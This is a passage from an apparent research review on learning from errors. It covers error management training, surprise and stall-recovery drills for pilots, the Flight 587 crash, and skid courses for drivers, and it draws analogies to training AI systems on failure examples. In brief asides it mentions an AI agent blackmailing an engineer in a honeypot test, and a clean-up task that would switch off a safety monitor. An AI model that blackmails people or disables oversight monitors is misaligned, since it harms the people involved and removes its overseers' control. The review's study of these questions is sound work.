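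The 0.80 figure may be too high, or at least the gap between it and 0.20 may be too large. The two figures come mostly from different experiments. Those with adaptive tests had about 49 people each and those with analogical tests about 127, and small studies are more likely to overstate effects when researchers prefer to report successes. However, 11 of the 24 studies in the meta-analysis were unpublished, so it did not depend only on results that journals had accepted. The gap may also be too large because the analogical group probably includes the four studies that measured performance during training, which would lower its average.

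The effect has also shrunk over time. The six studies dated 1994 or earlier found effects between 0.95 and 1.44, while the 18 later ones have a simple average of about 0.33. All six early studies were small and used step-by-step training for comparison. Later researchers often used a harder comparison, with people who also explored. That may explain part of the decline, but a new experiment is still likely to find an effect smaller than 0.80.

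The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for its size. In the PowerPoint experiment, error management training had an advantage of 0.75 on the adaptive subtasks and none on the analogical ones. The same students took both kinds of test, so differences between studies can't explain that gap.

### Why errors might help

Keith and Frese propose two mechanisms, emotion control and metacognition. Emotion control means keeping frustration and worry in check so that attention stays on the task. Metacognition means planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own thinking. An error makes people stop and look for its cause, and they practise both skills before they need them in the test.

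The experimenters measured metacognition by having students think aloud during training and calculating the share of statements that showed planning, monitoring or evaluation. They measured emotion control with a questionnaire after the test, with items such as whether the student had calmly considered how to continue when difficulties arose. Students in error management training scored higher on both measures, and students with higher scores did better on the adaptive subtasks. When the experimenters controlled for both measures, the type of training no longer predicted performance.

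That result fits the theory well, but it is weaker than it sounds. Students rated their emotion control after the test, so those who had done badly may have rated themselves lower as a result. The error-avoidance group happened to know more of the relevant computer functions already, and the advantage of error management training was statistically significant only after adjusting for computer experience. The experiment also tested metacognition more directly, by giving some students in error management training extra instructions to ask themselves questions such as "What is my problem? What am I trying to achieve?" These students did ask more of these questions, but they performed no better than students who had only the usual encouragement. Keith and Frese suggest that the practice was too short for the questions to help.

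Later work supports metacognition more than emotion control. *Making Errors and Visualizing Success* (Brucher, 2020) reviews several studies in which metacognition accounted for the benefit. It also describes a larger experiment by Bell and Kozlowski (2008) that found no significant link between emotion-control strategies and either kind of transfer. *Examining the Impact of Error Encouragement on Training Outcomes* (Lyons, 2014) tested both mechanisms in two experiments and found support for neither. People may well learn to think about their errors, but nobody has shown conclusively that this is what helps them with new problems.

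### Errors, exploration and encouragement

Error management training combines exploration, errors and a message that errors are welcome. Heimbeck and colleagues tested what the message adds. They taught 87 students to use a spreadsheet, in three groups of 29. Two groups worked through hard tasks without guidance, but only one was told that errors were welcome. The third group followed written steps.

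Students who explored without encouragement did not do significantly better than those who followed the steps. Students who explored with encouragement beat both groups, and still did so on harder tasks a week later, when their advantage over the step-by-step group was 0.63 for tasks of medium difficulty. The meta-analysis suggests that what the trainer says about errors matters less than it did in this experiment, since encouragement added only 0.19 on average when both groups explored.

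Encouragement may work by keeping people attentive after a failure. *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) replicated the finding that people tend to tune out when they fail. Corrective feedback and framing the outcome as a loss both reduced this tendency.

Telling people to make as many errors as possible may be unnecessary, though. Lyons tested a compromise in which learners tried to avoid errors but treated any they made as lessons. On a decision-making task, the compromise and standard error management did about equally well on adaptive tests, and both did better than error avoidance. Trainers in dangerous occupations would probably prefer the compromise. But on a task that required fine hand movements, it did worse than both standard error management and error avoidance.

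The best evidence that errors matter apart from exploration comes from medicine. In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 212 emergency-medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) to three versions of a one-hour online course on reading head CT scans. All three versions used the same nine cases and written explanations. One group read each explanation first. The other two studied the scan and answered questions before reading the explanation. One of these two groups answered hard questions, such as what type of bleeding the scan showed and where, and got 51.4% of them wrong. The other only had to spot bleeding of any type and got 15.8% of its questions wrong.

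In a test straight afterwards, the group with hard questions scored 60.6% on unfamiliar scans, compared with 45.2% for the group with easy questions and 40.9% for the group that read first. The reported confidence intervals imply that the hard-question group outscored the easy-question group by about 0.9 standard deviations. On scans like those in the course, all three groups scored between 73% and 76%. Exploring with easy questions, which produced few errors, was not significantly better than reading first, and making many errors helped only on unfamiliar scans.

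The errors may not have caused the gain, because hard questions also make people look more closely. But closer looking should have improved scores on familiar scans too, and it didn't. Only 150 residents completed the test, and more dropped out of the two question groups than out of the reading group, which could have left the question groups more motivated. Dropout cannot easily explain the gap between the two question groups, though, because they lost similar shares of their members (36% and 32%). Aliaga and colleagues also found that first-year residents, who made the most errors on the hard questions, gained more than senior residents.

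### Learning from other people's errors

In dangerous work, people often can't learn by making errors themselves. They seem to learn more from stories about other people's errors than from stories of success, though less than from their own errors.

Of these studies, the firefighter experiment is the closest to learning from accident reports. Joung and colleagues drew their case stories, with or without errors by the commander, from real incidents. A typical error was to underestimate the crews and equipment that a fire required. According to Keith and Frese, the firefighters who had studied errors identified more problems in how crews fought the fire in new scenarios. That skill is useful, but the error stories had given them practice in something close to it, and the result does not show that they would command a fire better.

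*Deliberate Error-Based Learning in Dental Radiography* (Yeung, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, by Gardner and Rich, which used a test closer to the job. Radiography students watched a video of a colleague examining a patient. One group saw a correct examination and discussed what had gone well. The other saw one full of errors and had to identify them and their implications. Each student then had 30 minutes to position and X-ray an actor with a simulated injury. The students who had studied the errors performed better, and their scores varied less.

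In 2000, Ivancic and Hesketh used a driving simulator to compare learners who made errors at the wheel with learners who were guided through other people's errors. They counted both groups' errors on later test drives. Heimbeck and colleagues report that people learned better from making errors themselves than from being guided through other people's. A simulator suits this kind of training because drivers see the result of a mistake at once and nobody gets hurt. Simulator scores can't establish that drivers have fewer accidents on real roads. The accident records of people who took skid courses are better evidence of that.

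Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, found a similar ranking with written material. Students read scientific texts, deliberately wrote false versions of the ideas and then corrected them. In a comparison condition, they found and corrected false versions that other students had written. Students did better on the test after making their own errors, although they did not recognise the benefit. The test asked them to apply an idea from one subject to a distant one, such as from vaccines to forest management.

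Wong's three experiments had only 120 participants in total, and the underlying effect is in doubt. *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* (2025) reports two preregistered attempts by other researchers to show that deliberate errors improve memory, and both failed. According to the paper, all the earlier evidence came from a single research group working with a single population. The failed attempts concerned memory and did not test distant subjects, so they don't refute Wong's result directly, but they do make it a poor basis for a training programme.

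### Contrary results

In three of the 24 studies in the meta-analysis, the alternative training worked better than error management training, and in two of them the effect was substantial. In 2001, Debowski and colleagues taught people to search an electronic database. A group given step-by-step guidance and immediate correction outperformed the error management group by about three quarters of a standard deviation (d of about −0.75). Database searches give poor feedback, because the system returns some records whether or not the search was sensible, and a beginner can't easily judge what is missing.

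Poor feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Wood and colleagues also used a database search, in 2000, and found an advantage of 0.69. Their learners had guided training first and error management training afterwards. Heimbeck and colleagues also suggest teaching the basics first and introducing errors later. Aliaga and colleagues favour the opposite order, based on a study of veterinary students learning to analyse blood smears. Those students all had instruction before they practised, and error management training gave them no advantage. The two recommendations may suit different tasks, since beginners learn less from failing at a database search.

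Gully and colleagues obtained the other large negative result in 2002, using a computer simulation that required quick decisions. People told to avoid errors outperformed the error management group by half a standard deviation (d = −0.50), although error management training did help people with high cognitive ability and those who were open to new experiences. Keith's dissertation found almost the reverse: ability predicted performance on novel tasks only after error-avoidance training, which suggests that error management training helped weaker learners catch up. Carter and Beier, in *The effectiveness of error management training with working-aged adults* (2010), studied 161 people with an average age of about 40 and found that the effect of the error instructions depended on age and ability together. These results are too inconsistent for a trainer to predict reliably who will benefit.

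Yeung and colleagues published the most recent null result in July 2026. They had 87 dental students take X-rays of an artificial head before and after a 15-minute lesson. In the lesson, half the students deliberately produced faulty images and corrected them, while the rest saw slides about the same faults. The two groups' imaging scores changed by almost the same amount (d = 0.07). More than 90% of the images were already acceptable before the lesson, which left little room for improvement. Students also saw a fault only after scanning the plate. The second round of X-rays repeated the same task, so it tested analogical transfer, where error management training usually has little advantage.

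Brucher's experiment with 135 students also found no difference (d = 0.09), but this doesn't count against error management training, because both groups received it. The experiment tested whether adding three minutes of mental rehearsal would help. Brucher lists knowledge, learning goals and growing confidence among the factors associated with better adaptive transfer, but not self-reported metacognition, an omission that bears on the proposed mechanism.

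### How far the results reach

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people at computers. Of the 24 studies in the meta-analysis, 18 taught software, three taught database searches and three used decision-making simulations. In 18 of the 24, the participants were university students. None measured performance on the job. The delays between training and testing were also short. Keith and Frese tested people straight after training, as did Aliaga and colleagues, while Heimbeck and colleagues waited a week. A firefighter or a pilot may wait years for the emergency they trained for, which is one reason airlines repeat their drills.

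Few of the tests measured safety. The CT experiment comes closest, because a missed haemorrhage can kill a patient, but even there the residents knew they were looking for something wrong. Most participants in these studies had a printed slide to copy or a list of calculations to complete. They had to work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but the experimenter had already told them what it was. Better scores on a new spreadsheet function don't show that someone would notice a new hazard that appeared without warning during routine work.

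The errors also had minor consequences. The PowerPoint students learned about the undo function before they started, and the worst outcome was a badly made slide. Heimbeck and colleagues expect error training to work only where people can explore safely, without worrying about the consequences. Case stories and simulators can provide such conditions for learning dangerous work. But some errors in the real work can't be undone, so a habit of trying things to see what happens would be a bad one to have in a chemical plant.

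The participants also already wanted to do the task correctly. Brucher, following Frese and Keith, separates errors, which are unintended departures from a goal, from violations, which are deliberate rule-breaking. Error management training deals with errors. A student who moves a rectangle instead of enlarging it still wants to enlarge it, and seeing it in the wrong place is enough to make the student look for the right command. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file while tidying a folder is in a similar position. But an agent that blackmails an engineer in a honeypot scenario may have carried out its plan without a mistake, and the experiments on people offer little guidance about how to change what a learner is trying to do.

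## Simulator experiments on emergency drills

Flight simulator experiments can test whether a trained person notices and handles a dangerous fault that appears without warning during routine work, which the software courses could not test. Most of the failure examples in these experiments are aircraft faults that the pilot practises recovering from, so drills are the closest human counterpart of recovery training.

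### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies they had practised in training. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency when it was presented as it is in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in situations that training does not normally use, and in forms the pilots had not met before. This time the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

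The pilots remembered the procedures, since they had just carried them out perfectly. Geven's explanation is that drills don't train pilots to recognise a failure. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises the response, but never has to work out that an engine has failed.

The second test changed the form of the emergencies and also made them less predictable, so we can't tell which change caused the errors. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also note that Casner's team reported no check that the pilots were surprised. Their own experiment used exactly the same emergency twice, an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to push the nose down first, even though the aircraft is already losing height.

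Twenty airline pilots practised the recovery and then faced the test stall once with warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. For the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot it would come at a landmark. For the unexpected stall, they said the next part of the session was about illusions of motion, then triggered the stall while the pilot was looking down at a scale for rating sickness.

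Of the 20 pilots, 16 began by pushing the nose down when warned, but only 6 did when surprised. The average response time rose from 2.0 seconds with warning to 4.1 seconds without it, although part of that was the time it took to look up. No pilot followed more of the procedure when surprised than when warned. All of them still recovered without coming near the aircraft's safety limits.

Several of these pilots made mistakes even when they were warned, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that more practice would have made them resistant to surprise. Casner's result makes this possibility less likely, because his pilots had mastered the familiar versions and still struggled.

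A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, briefed 45 airline pilots on the stall procedure and then stalled the aircraft during what the pilots believed was a familiarization flight. All 45 recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. The procedure was new at the time and no pilot flew the same stall expecting it, so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliarity with the procedure. Experience may not help much either. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, found that student, private and commercial pilots all handled unexpected engine failures and stalls worse than expected ones, with no significant difference by expertise.

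These four experiments measure how much of a drilled skill disappears when the emergency looks different from the drill or comes as a surprise. They don't show that another kind of drill would preserve more of it.

### Varying the drill

In 2018, several members of the same Dutch team compared two versions of one drill in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty airline pilots, ten in each group, flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. When one engine fails, the other makes the aircraft turn and roll to one side. At normal speed the pilot can counter this with the rudder and ailerons, the surfaces that turn and roll the aircraft. Below about 80 knots these surfaces are too weak to do so, and adding power on the good engine makes the roll worse.

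Each pilot practised on 14 short runs: six takeoffs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with an engine failure, and four low passes with a rudder failure. Pilots in the predictable group heard beforehand which fault was coming and how to respond. They finished one kind of run before starting the next, with many exact repeats. Pilots in the varied group heard beforehand only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was and how to respond after the first of every two runs. Their three kinds of run alternated, and the wind, the timing of the fault and the side it affected kept changing. Both groups spent about 30 minutes at the controls.

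In the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport and had to fly a circuit and land. The right engine lost 60% of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. The pilots had practised with engine and rudder faults separately, but had never faced both together or had to land in that state.

Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group reacted to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the circuit, the varied group had the working engine at an average of 19% of full power, and the predictable group had it at 56%. The varied group's advantage was in knowing how to respond to the faults, since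 it did not identify them significantly faster.

If the two drills were equally good, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The size of the gap is much less certain, because with ten pilots in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the 70-point difference runs from about 27 to 87 points. The assignment was not fully random, since the researchers moved three pilots with relevant experience into the predictable group to balance the two. If this had any effect, it should have helped the predictable group.

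Unlike pilots in the predictable drill, those in the varied drill had no forewarning, saw more versions of each fault, and had to switch between faults. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so an airline that copied only one of them might not get the same benefit.

The varied group took longer to identify the faults during practice, so its advantage appeared only afterwards, as with error management training. The result also fits learning theory's prediction that a wider range of tasks should help when similar situations call for different safe actions. For example, adding power is usually a good response to low speed, but not when only one engine is working properly and the aircraft is already too slow.

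### Where the benefit stopped

Between the practice and the main test, every pilot faced a surprise fault in the airspeed indicator, unrelated to engines or rudders. From takeoff, the indicator read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. A pilot could discover this by comparing the reading with other signs, such as the aircraft's pitch and ground speed.

Here the varied group had no significant advantage. Its pilots took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the others took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated how startled they had been at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5.

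This strengthens the main result, because if the varied group had contained better pilots, or if its training had made them calmer in any surprise, it should have done better with the faulty indicator too. The group therefore most likely made its nine successful landings because its pilots understood how uneven thrust, speed and the controls affect one another.

The main test required adaptive transfer, because none of the pilots had practised the landing, but its faults were of kinds they knew. The faulty indicator was closer to an unseen hazard. Varied practice with one family of faults prepared pilots for a new and harder fault in that family, but gave them no measurable protection against a fault outside it. If language models learn in a similar way, training on many different blackmail scenarios could help with a new kind of blackmail but not with the clean-up job that would switch off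 a safety monitor.

The evidence for the limit is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Only nine pilots in each group supplied an identification time, and the varied group's 18-second lead is about half a standard deviation. A comparison of groups this small would usually fail to detect a real effect of that size. Identification times also did not differ clearly between the groups in the main test, although their landings did, and the indicator test had no comparable score for flying. Pilots' ratings of how well they understood the problem are a fairer comparison. The varied group rated its understanding higher in the main test (3.95 against 3.10 out of 5) but not in the indicator test (3.0 against 3.3).

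Many in aviation hope for broader benefits from training. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a procedure for each, so pilots need a general ability to adapt. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that practice with varied, unexpected scenarios could extinguish the fear response that real surprises cause. The identical startle ratings at Delft don't support that suggestion, though half an hour of practice may be too little to change the response.

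### Rehearsing the unsafe step

Some drills require the pilot to do something wrong first. To practise recovering from a full stall, somebody has to stall the aircraft, and a pilot who does so must continue through a series of alarms that require immediate action in normal service. Some instructors fear that the exercise teaches pilots to ignore the alarms. Others value it because it shows pilots how a stall develops. Aviation regulators use the term "negative training" for training that unintentionally makes pilots less safe. The term is unrelated to negative examples in machine learning. The fear of negative training has some basis in accidents such as the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587, where investigators listed the airline's training among the contributing factors. Because of this risk, Schroeder's team switched off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column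 to warn of a stall, while pilots were flying into their practice stalls.

Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested the fear directly in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Forty airline pilots each practised 12 stall recoveries, covering three stages of severity at low and high altitude. Half slowed the aircraft themselves and, in most exercises, flew past one or more alarms before recovering. The other half began each exercise with the simulator paused at the point where recovery was due, and had to act as soon as it started moving.

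All the pilots recovered from an announced stall before the training and from a surprise stall after it. In the surprise stall, a gust hit the aircraft at 3,000 feet while the pilot was looking away to adjust the autopilot. The p value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large between the groups' changes if the two kinds of training had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

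| Measure | Flew past alarms: before | Flew past alarms: after | Recovered at once: before | Recovered at once: after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (seconds) | 1.38 | 2.36 | 1.13 | 2.49 | 0.212 |
| Lowest load on the aircraft (g) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Felt time pressure (0–100) | 46.5 | 66.3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 0.014 |

Reaction time is the most direct test of the fear. Both groups recorded longer times in the second test, partly because timing started at the gust, whereas in the first test it started at the alarm. The relevant comparison is between the groups after training, when the pilots who had rehearsed flying past alarms reacted slightly sooner than the others. Given the standard errors, this rehearsal is unlikely to have delayed reactions by more than about 0.2 seconds.

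*Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), a longer report on the same pilots, describes two more tests. In one, a warning sounded because the aircraft was heading for a mountain, and in the other, the stall alarm went off although nothing was wrong. If the exercise had taught pilots to discount alarms in general, those who had flown past them should have been slower to climb away from the mountain, but the groups did not differ significantly in either test. In the mountain test, one pilot in each group stalled while climbing and hit the ground, although both had practised a dozen stall recoveries a few minutes earlier.

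The load on the aircraft is harder to interpret. Pushing the nose down reduces the load on the wings, so a lower load means a harder push. After training, the pilots who had flown past alarms pushed less hard than the others, though the direct comparison between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.070). Landman and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have understood the stall better and recovered more smoothly, or that they may have hesitated, which would be a bad sign because pilots are known to be reluctant to push hard enough. They say that a hard push is neither good nor bad in itself.

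The time-pressure ratings are evidence against the idea that pilots flew past the alarms. Pilots who had chosen when to begin each practice stall felt much more rushed when they faced a real surprise, while the other group's rating barely changed. This was one of the clearer differences in the experiment, but it was not accompanied by slower reactions or more stress.

In the last test, pilots saw six situations with the speed display covered and judged whether each was a stall. The median score was six for pilots who had flown past alarms and five for the immediate-recovery group, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The groups differed most on violent shaking caused by flying too fast, which four pilots in the immediate-recovery group and none in the other group mistook for a stall. The published p value for that item is 0.035, but an exact calculation,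 which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.11. Picking out the largest of six differences also makes a chance result more likely.

The 2023 paper concludes that experiencing the progression of a stall improves pilots' performance. This conclusion rests mainly on the gentler push and the better recognition. Both differences narrowly missed significance in direct comparisons, and they were among many measures tested without correction for multiple comparisons. The 2022 report, by contrast, concludes that the few effects on flying performance were probably due to chance. It also calculates that the study had only a 68% to 82% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, depending on the measure. The data support the narrower conclusion that a short session of flying past alarms did not make these pilots slower to respond to them. Both publications sensibly recommend a mixture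 of the two exercises.

These pilots were also unlikely to pick up a bad habit from half an hour in a simulator. They had an average of about 8,400 hours in medium or large jets, and they knew that the instructor wanted them to fly past the alarms only for the exercise. A novice or a language model in imitation training might pick up such a habit more easily.

### Minutes later, in the same simulator

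Neither of the experiments that compared kinds of training retested the pilots weeks later. The Delft pilots took their main test in the same session as their practice, so it is unclear whether the varied drill gave them a lasting understanding or an advantage that fades within days. They also practised and took the test in the same simulated aircraft, so the varied group may have partly learned how that model behaves at low speed. The experiment did not test whether what they learned would help in another aircraft or in real flight.

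Simulated surprises are milder than real ones. In the main Delft test, average surprise on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.5 in the varied group and 3.1 in the predictable group, and all the pilots knew they could not be hurt. Real danger may disrupt thinking more. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a recent simulator study, found that pilots who were more strongly startled were slower on a listening task they did while flying. The study did not compare ways of training, so it can't show whether varied practice would still help a badly startled pilot.

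## Accident and injury records after emergency training

Accident and injury records from the years after a drill measure the harm that drills are supposed to prevent. They are harder to interpret than simulator experiments because trained people often differ from untrained people in ways other than their training.

### Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, left New York for Santo Domingo 1 minute 40 seconds behind a Boeing 747. Large aircraft leave wake turbulence, a trail of rotating air that can roll an aircraft behind them. The first officer, who was flying, had asked the captain before takeoff whether he was happy with the distance from the 747. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the rest of the flight.

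The aircraft met the 747's wake twice, 15 seconds apart. The first encounter was mild, but the first officer turned the control wheel rapidly from side to side. At the second, the aircraft was already banking 23° to the left in a turn, and the wake alone would have rolled it about 10° further. A modest turn of the wheel would have corrected that, but the first officer turned it sharply to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal to its limit, then swung the rudder fully left, right, left and right again. The swings made the aircraft slide further and further sideways. Within seven seconds the tail fin broke off, under about twice the highest load that engineers expect in service. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died.

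The fin was stronger than the certification rules required, and the wake did not break it. The aircraft would have stabilized if the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin failed.

### What the airline's course taught

American Airlines began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996, after a review of airliner accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause. Airline pilots then generally had not practiced recovering from extreme angles. The course gave them 6.5 hours in a classroom, followed by simulator sessions.

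The classroom part encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help roll the aircraft level. The first officer's booklet called the rudder "the most effective roll control" when the wings meet the air at a steep angle, but the wings of Flight 587 were not at a steep angle to the air. In a video of the class, pilots were also told to use small amounts of rudder, applied smoothly, so the course did not teach the violent swings that broke the fin.

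The simulator exercise was more misleading. Instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and gave the usual wake warnings. After light turbulence, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10° one way and then past 90° the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had programmed the simulator to ignore the wheel and the rudder until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors urged them to react quickly.

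The exercise exaggerated the hazard of wake encounters. Pilots of large airliners who reported such encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30° or less, and none reported more than 60°. The exercise also hid the danger of large rudder inputs. A pilot who pushed the pedal fully saw no response at first, and the simulator could not reproduce the sideways forces that this causes in a real aircraft.

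Investigators tested the exercise in December 2002 with six pilots. On the first attempt, all six used full wheel and some rudder. They then tried four prescribed methods, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was 104° to 107° with every method, so by this measure the gentlest worked as well as the most forceful, but three pilots called the gentlest the worst. The pilots could learn almost nothing from the exercise about how much wheel and rudder they needed.

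The first officer of Flight 587 had been through the airline's simulator training four times. In the exercise, a small roll one way came before a violent roll the other way. The flight was similar: the wake rolled the aircraft slightly to the left, and then his own inputs rolled it sharply to the right. The NTSB concluded that he probably mistook the effects of his own inputs for the wake and so kept trying to counter them.

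### Training or rudder design

Some evidence suggests that the first officer had this habit before his simulator training. In 1997, a captain saw him respond to wake turbulence in a Boeing 727 by pushing the pedals rapidly from side to side. When the captain objected, the first officer insisted that he had been taught to do this in the course. By then he had taken the classroom part but not the simulator part, so the simulator exercise may have reinforced the habit but could not have started it. The investigators found no example from before the classroom part, but they were relying on colleagues' memories.

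The rudder design contributed too. At Flight 587's speed, the pedals reached their limit after about 30% of the movement available on the ground, and they needed less force than those of any other airliner the investigators compared. Pilots had not learned this in training. The first officer may have intended a moderate correction but got all the rudder available.

The NTSB named his "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" as the cause of the loads that broke the fin. It listed two contributing factors, the rudder design first and elements of the airline's course second. The staff draft had listed the course first, and two of the five board members objected to the change. One of them, Carol Carmody, argued that the rudder had caused no trouble in some 16 million hours until a pilot trained on this course used it. Carmody said the board made the change because it had to look to the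 future. If so, the order partly reflected what the board most wanted fixed.

Airbus and American blamed each other. Airbus emphasised that all four reported cases of high sideways loads on the A300-600 had occurred at American (Learmount and Warwick, *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident*). It also denied that the rudder's sensitivity had mattered and said it had repeatedly told the airline that its training was wrong (AIN, *Airbus, airline react to NTSB findings*, 2007). American accused Airbus of concealing what it had known about the rudder for 12 years (AVweb, *Airbus Accused Of Not Sharing Information*). It also maintained that its course had saved lives (Sobie, *Upset-recovery programme at the centre of investigation*).

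Letters from 1997 support part of each side's case. Airbus, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, jointly told American Airlines that its course was "excellent" but put too much emphasis on the rudder. The airline's chief pilot replied that the course did not advocate "rudder first". One of the airline's own managers had already warned internally that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the main way to control roll. The Airbus manual included the fact that pedal movement was restricted at high speed, but not the size of the restriction.

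Later events suggest that the rudder was a hazard even without this course. In 2012, the FAA noted that pilots of aircraft with similar rudder systems had kept making full reversals even though training now emphasized the danger much more. It concluded that "training alone is inadequate", and its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2012) required airlines either to modify the controls or to install a warning to stop moving the rudder. A later FAA rule, *Yaw Maneuver Conditions*, requires new airliner designs to withstand rapid reversals.

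The course's simulator exercise still had serious faults, whatever the aircraft. But one crash can't show how often such a course does harm, or whether this one prevented other accidents, as American claimed. To find out, researchers need accident rates for large numbers of trained and untrained people, which studies of drivers can supply.

### Skid courses

Skid courses let drivers lose control of a car in a safe place, so they are one of the closest human equivalents of training AI systems on examples of failure. Research in Norway found that the courses did harm, while research in Finland and the United States found no measurable effect.

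The Norwegian investigation concluded that courses on slippery surfaces had significantly increased accident rates. One proposed explanation is that drivers overestimated the danger before the course, and the course reduced their sense of risk more than it reduced the risk itself. Suppose the risk of a crash grows with the square of speed, and a course cuts the true risk at any given speed by 10% but the perceived risk by 30%. A driver who speeds up until the road feels as risky as before will drive about 20% faster. The true risk will then be about 29% higher than before the course, even though the course made the driver safer at any given speed.

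Finland made skid training compulsory for new drivers in 1990. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 41,000 novice drivers, half of whom had got their licences in 1989, before the change, and half in 1990. About 75% replied. The two groups did not differ in accidents on slippery roads, among either men or women.

The course was compulsory, so cautious drivers were not more likely than reckless ones to take it. However, other changes from one year to the next can distort this before-and-after comparison. For example, a harder winter for the second group could have hidden a benefit of the course. Drivers also reported their own accidents, and some may have forgotten or left out minor ones.

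The American study, *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015), followed 2,976 students aged 16 and 17 from a driving school in Maryland. It offered a free 90-minute skid course to 1,481 of them, chosen at random. Students drove a car with a frame that the instructor could raise to reduce the tyres' grip, so that the car skidded at only 10 to 20 miles per hour. Instructors emphasised avoiding skids by slowing down and steering smoothly, rather than recovering from them.

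Only 234 students took the course. Police records showed 100 crashes in the group offered the course and 100 in the group not offered it. Adjusted for time, the offered group's crash rate was 1.01 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.34).

The course may still have reduced crashes. If it had cut them by 30% among the 16% of students who took it, the whole offered group would have had only about five fewer crashes, far too few to detect. When Farmer and Wells estimated the effect of actually taking the course, the confidence interval ran from an 85% reduction in crashes to a more than sevenfold increase.

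Students who took the course had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 9.1 for those who declined. This comparison would make the course look better, but students who volunteer for safety training may already be more careful drivers, or may drive less. The difference is also only about four crashes, so it could be due to chance.

Earlier research on driver education had similar problems. Farmer and Wells describe a 1954 review in which 13 of 17 studies reported benefits. Critics later showed that people who took driver education were more often female, came from richer families and drove fewer miles. In a randomised trial that ran from 1977 to 1983, trained students had fewer crashes per licensed driver in their first six months. But they also got their licences sooner, and later analyses that accounted for this found that training increased crashes per student.

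### Does skid training make drivers overconfident?

The usual explanation for harmful skid courses is that they increase drivers' confidence more than their ability. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, finds this plausible for advanced driving courses in general, and adds that participants in some studies were more likely to crash than other teenagers, or crashed sooner. The explanation is correct only if the course raises confidence, the extra confidence makes drivers take more risks, and those risks outweigh any gain in skill.

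The Finnish researchers tested the first step by asking another 1,300 drivers about their skills and worries. Drivers who had taken the skid course were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads, but the larger survey had found no detectable increase in accidents. The drivers may not have acted on their confidence, or the course may have improved their skill enough to cancel the extra risk. The survey does not show which explanation is correct.

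The Maryland course does not seem to have raised confidence. On a seven-point scale, students who had taken it rated their overall confidence at 5.72, and those who had not been offered it rated theirs at 5.76. Fewer than a third of those contacted completed the survey. Many did so more than two years after the course, so an early rise in confidence could have faded. Speeding tickets are a more direct sign of risk-taking, and students who were offered the course got them at almost the same rate (15.9 per 100,000 days) as those who were not (16.2). But so few students took the course that this comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

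The emphasis on avoidance may explain why confidence didn't rise. In these courses, students learn how easily they lose control, and some find that they cannot recover. Farmer and Wells cite an Israeli course of four to five hours, also designed to teach drivers to recognise risks, that made them see speeding and wet roads as more dangerous. Overconfidence is therefore a reasonable explanation for the Norwegian result, but none of these studies tracked whether the same drivers became more confident, then took more risks on the road, then crashed more.

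On Flight 587, the first officer overestimated the danger of wake turbulence, and his training encouraged this, so overconfidence doesn't explain the accident well either. Emergency training can do harm by making people too afraid of a hazard as well as too relaxed about it.

### An obstetric drill with a better record

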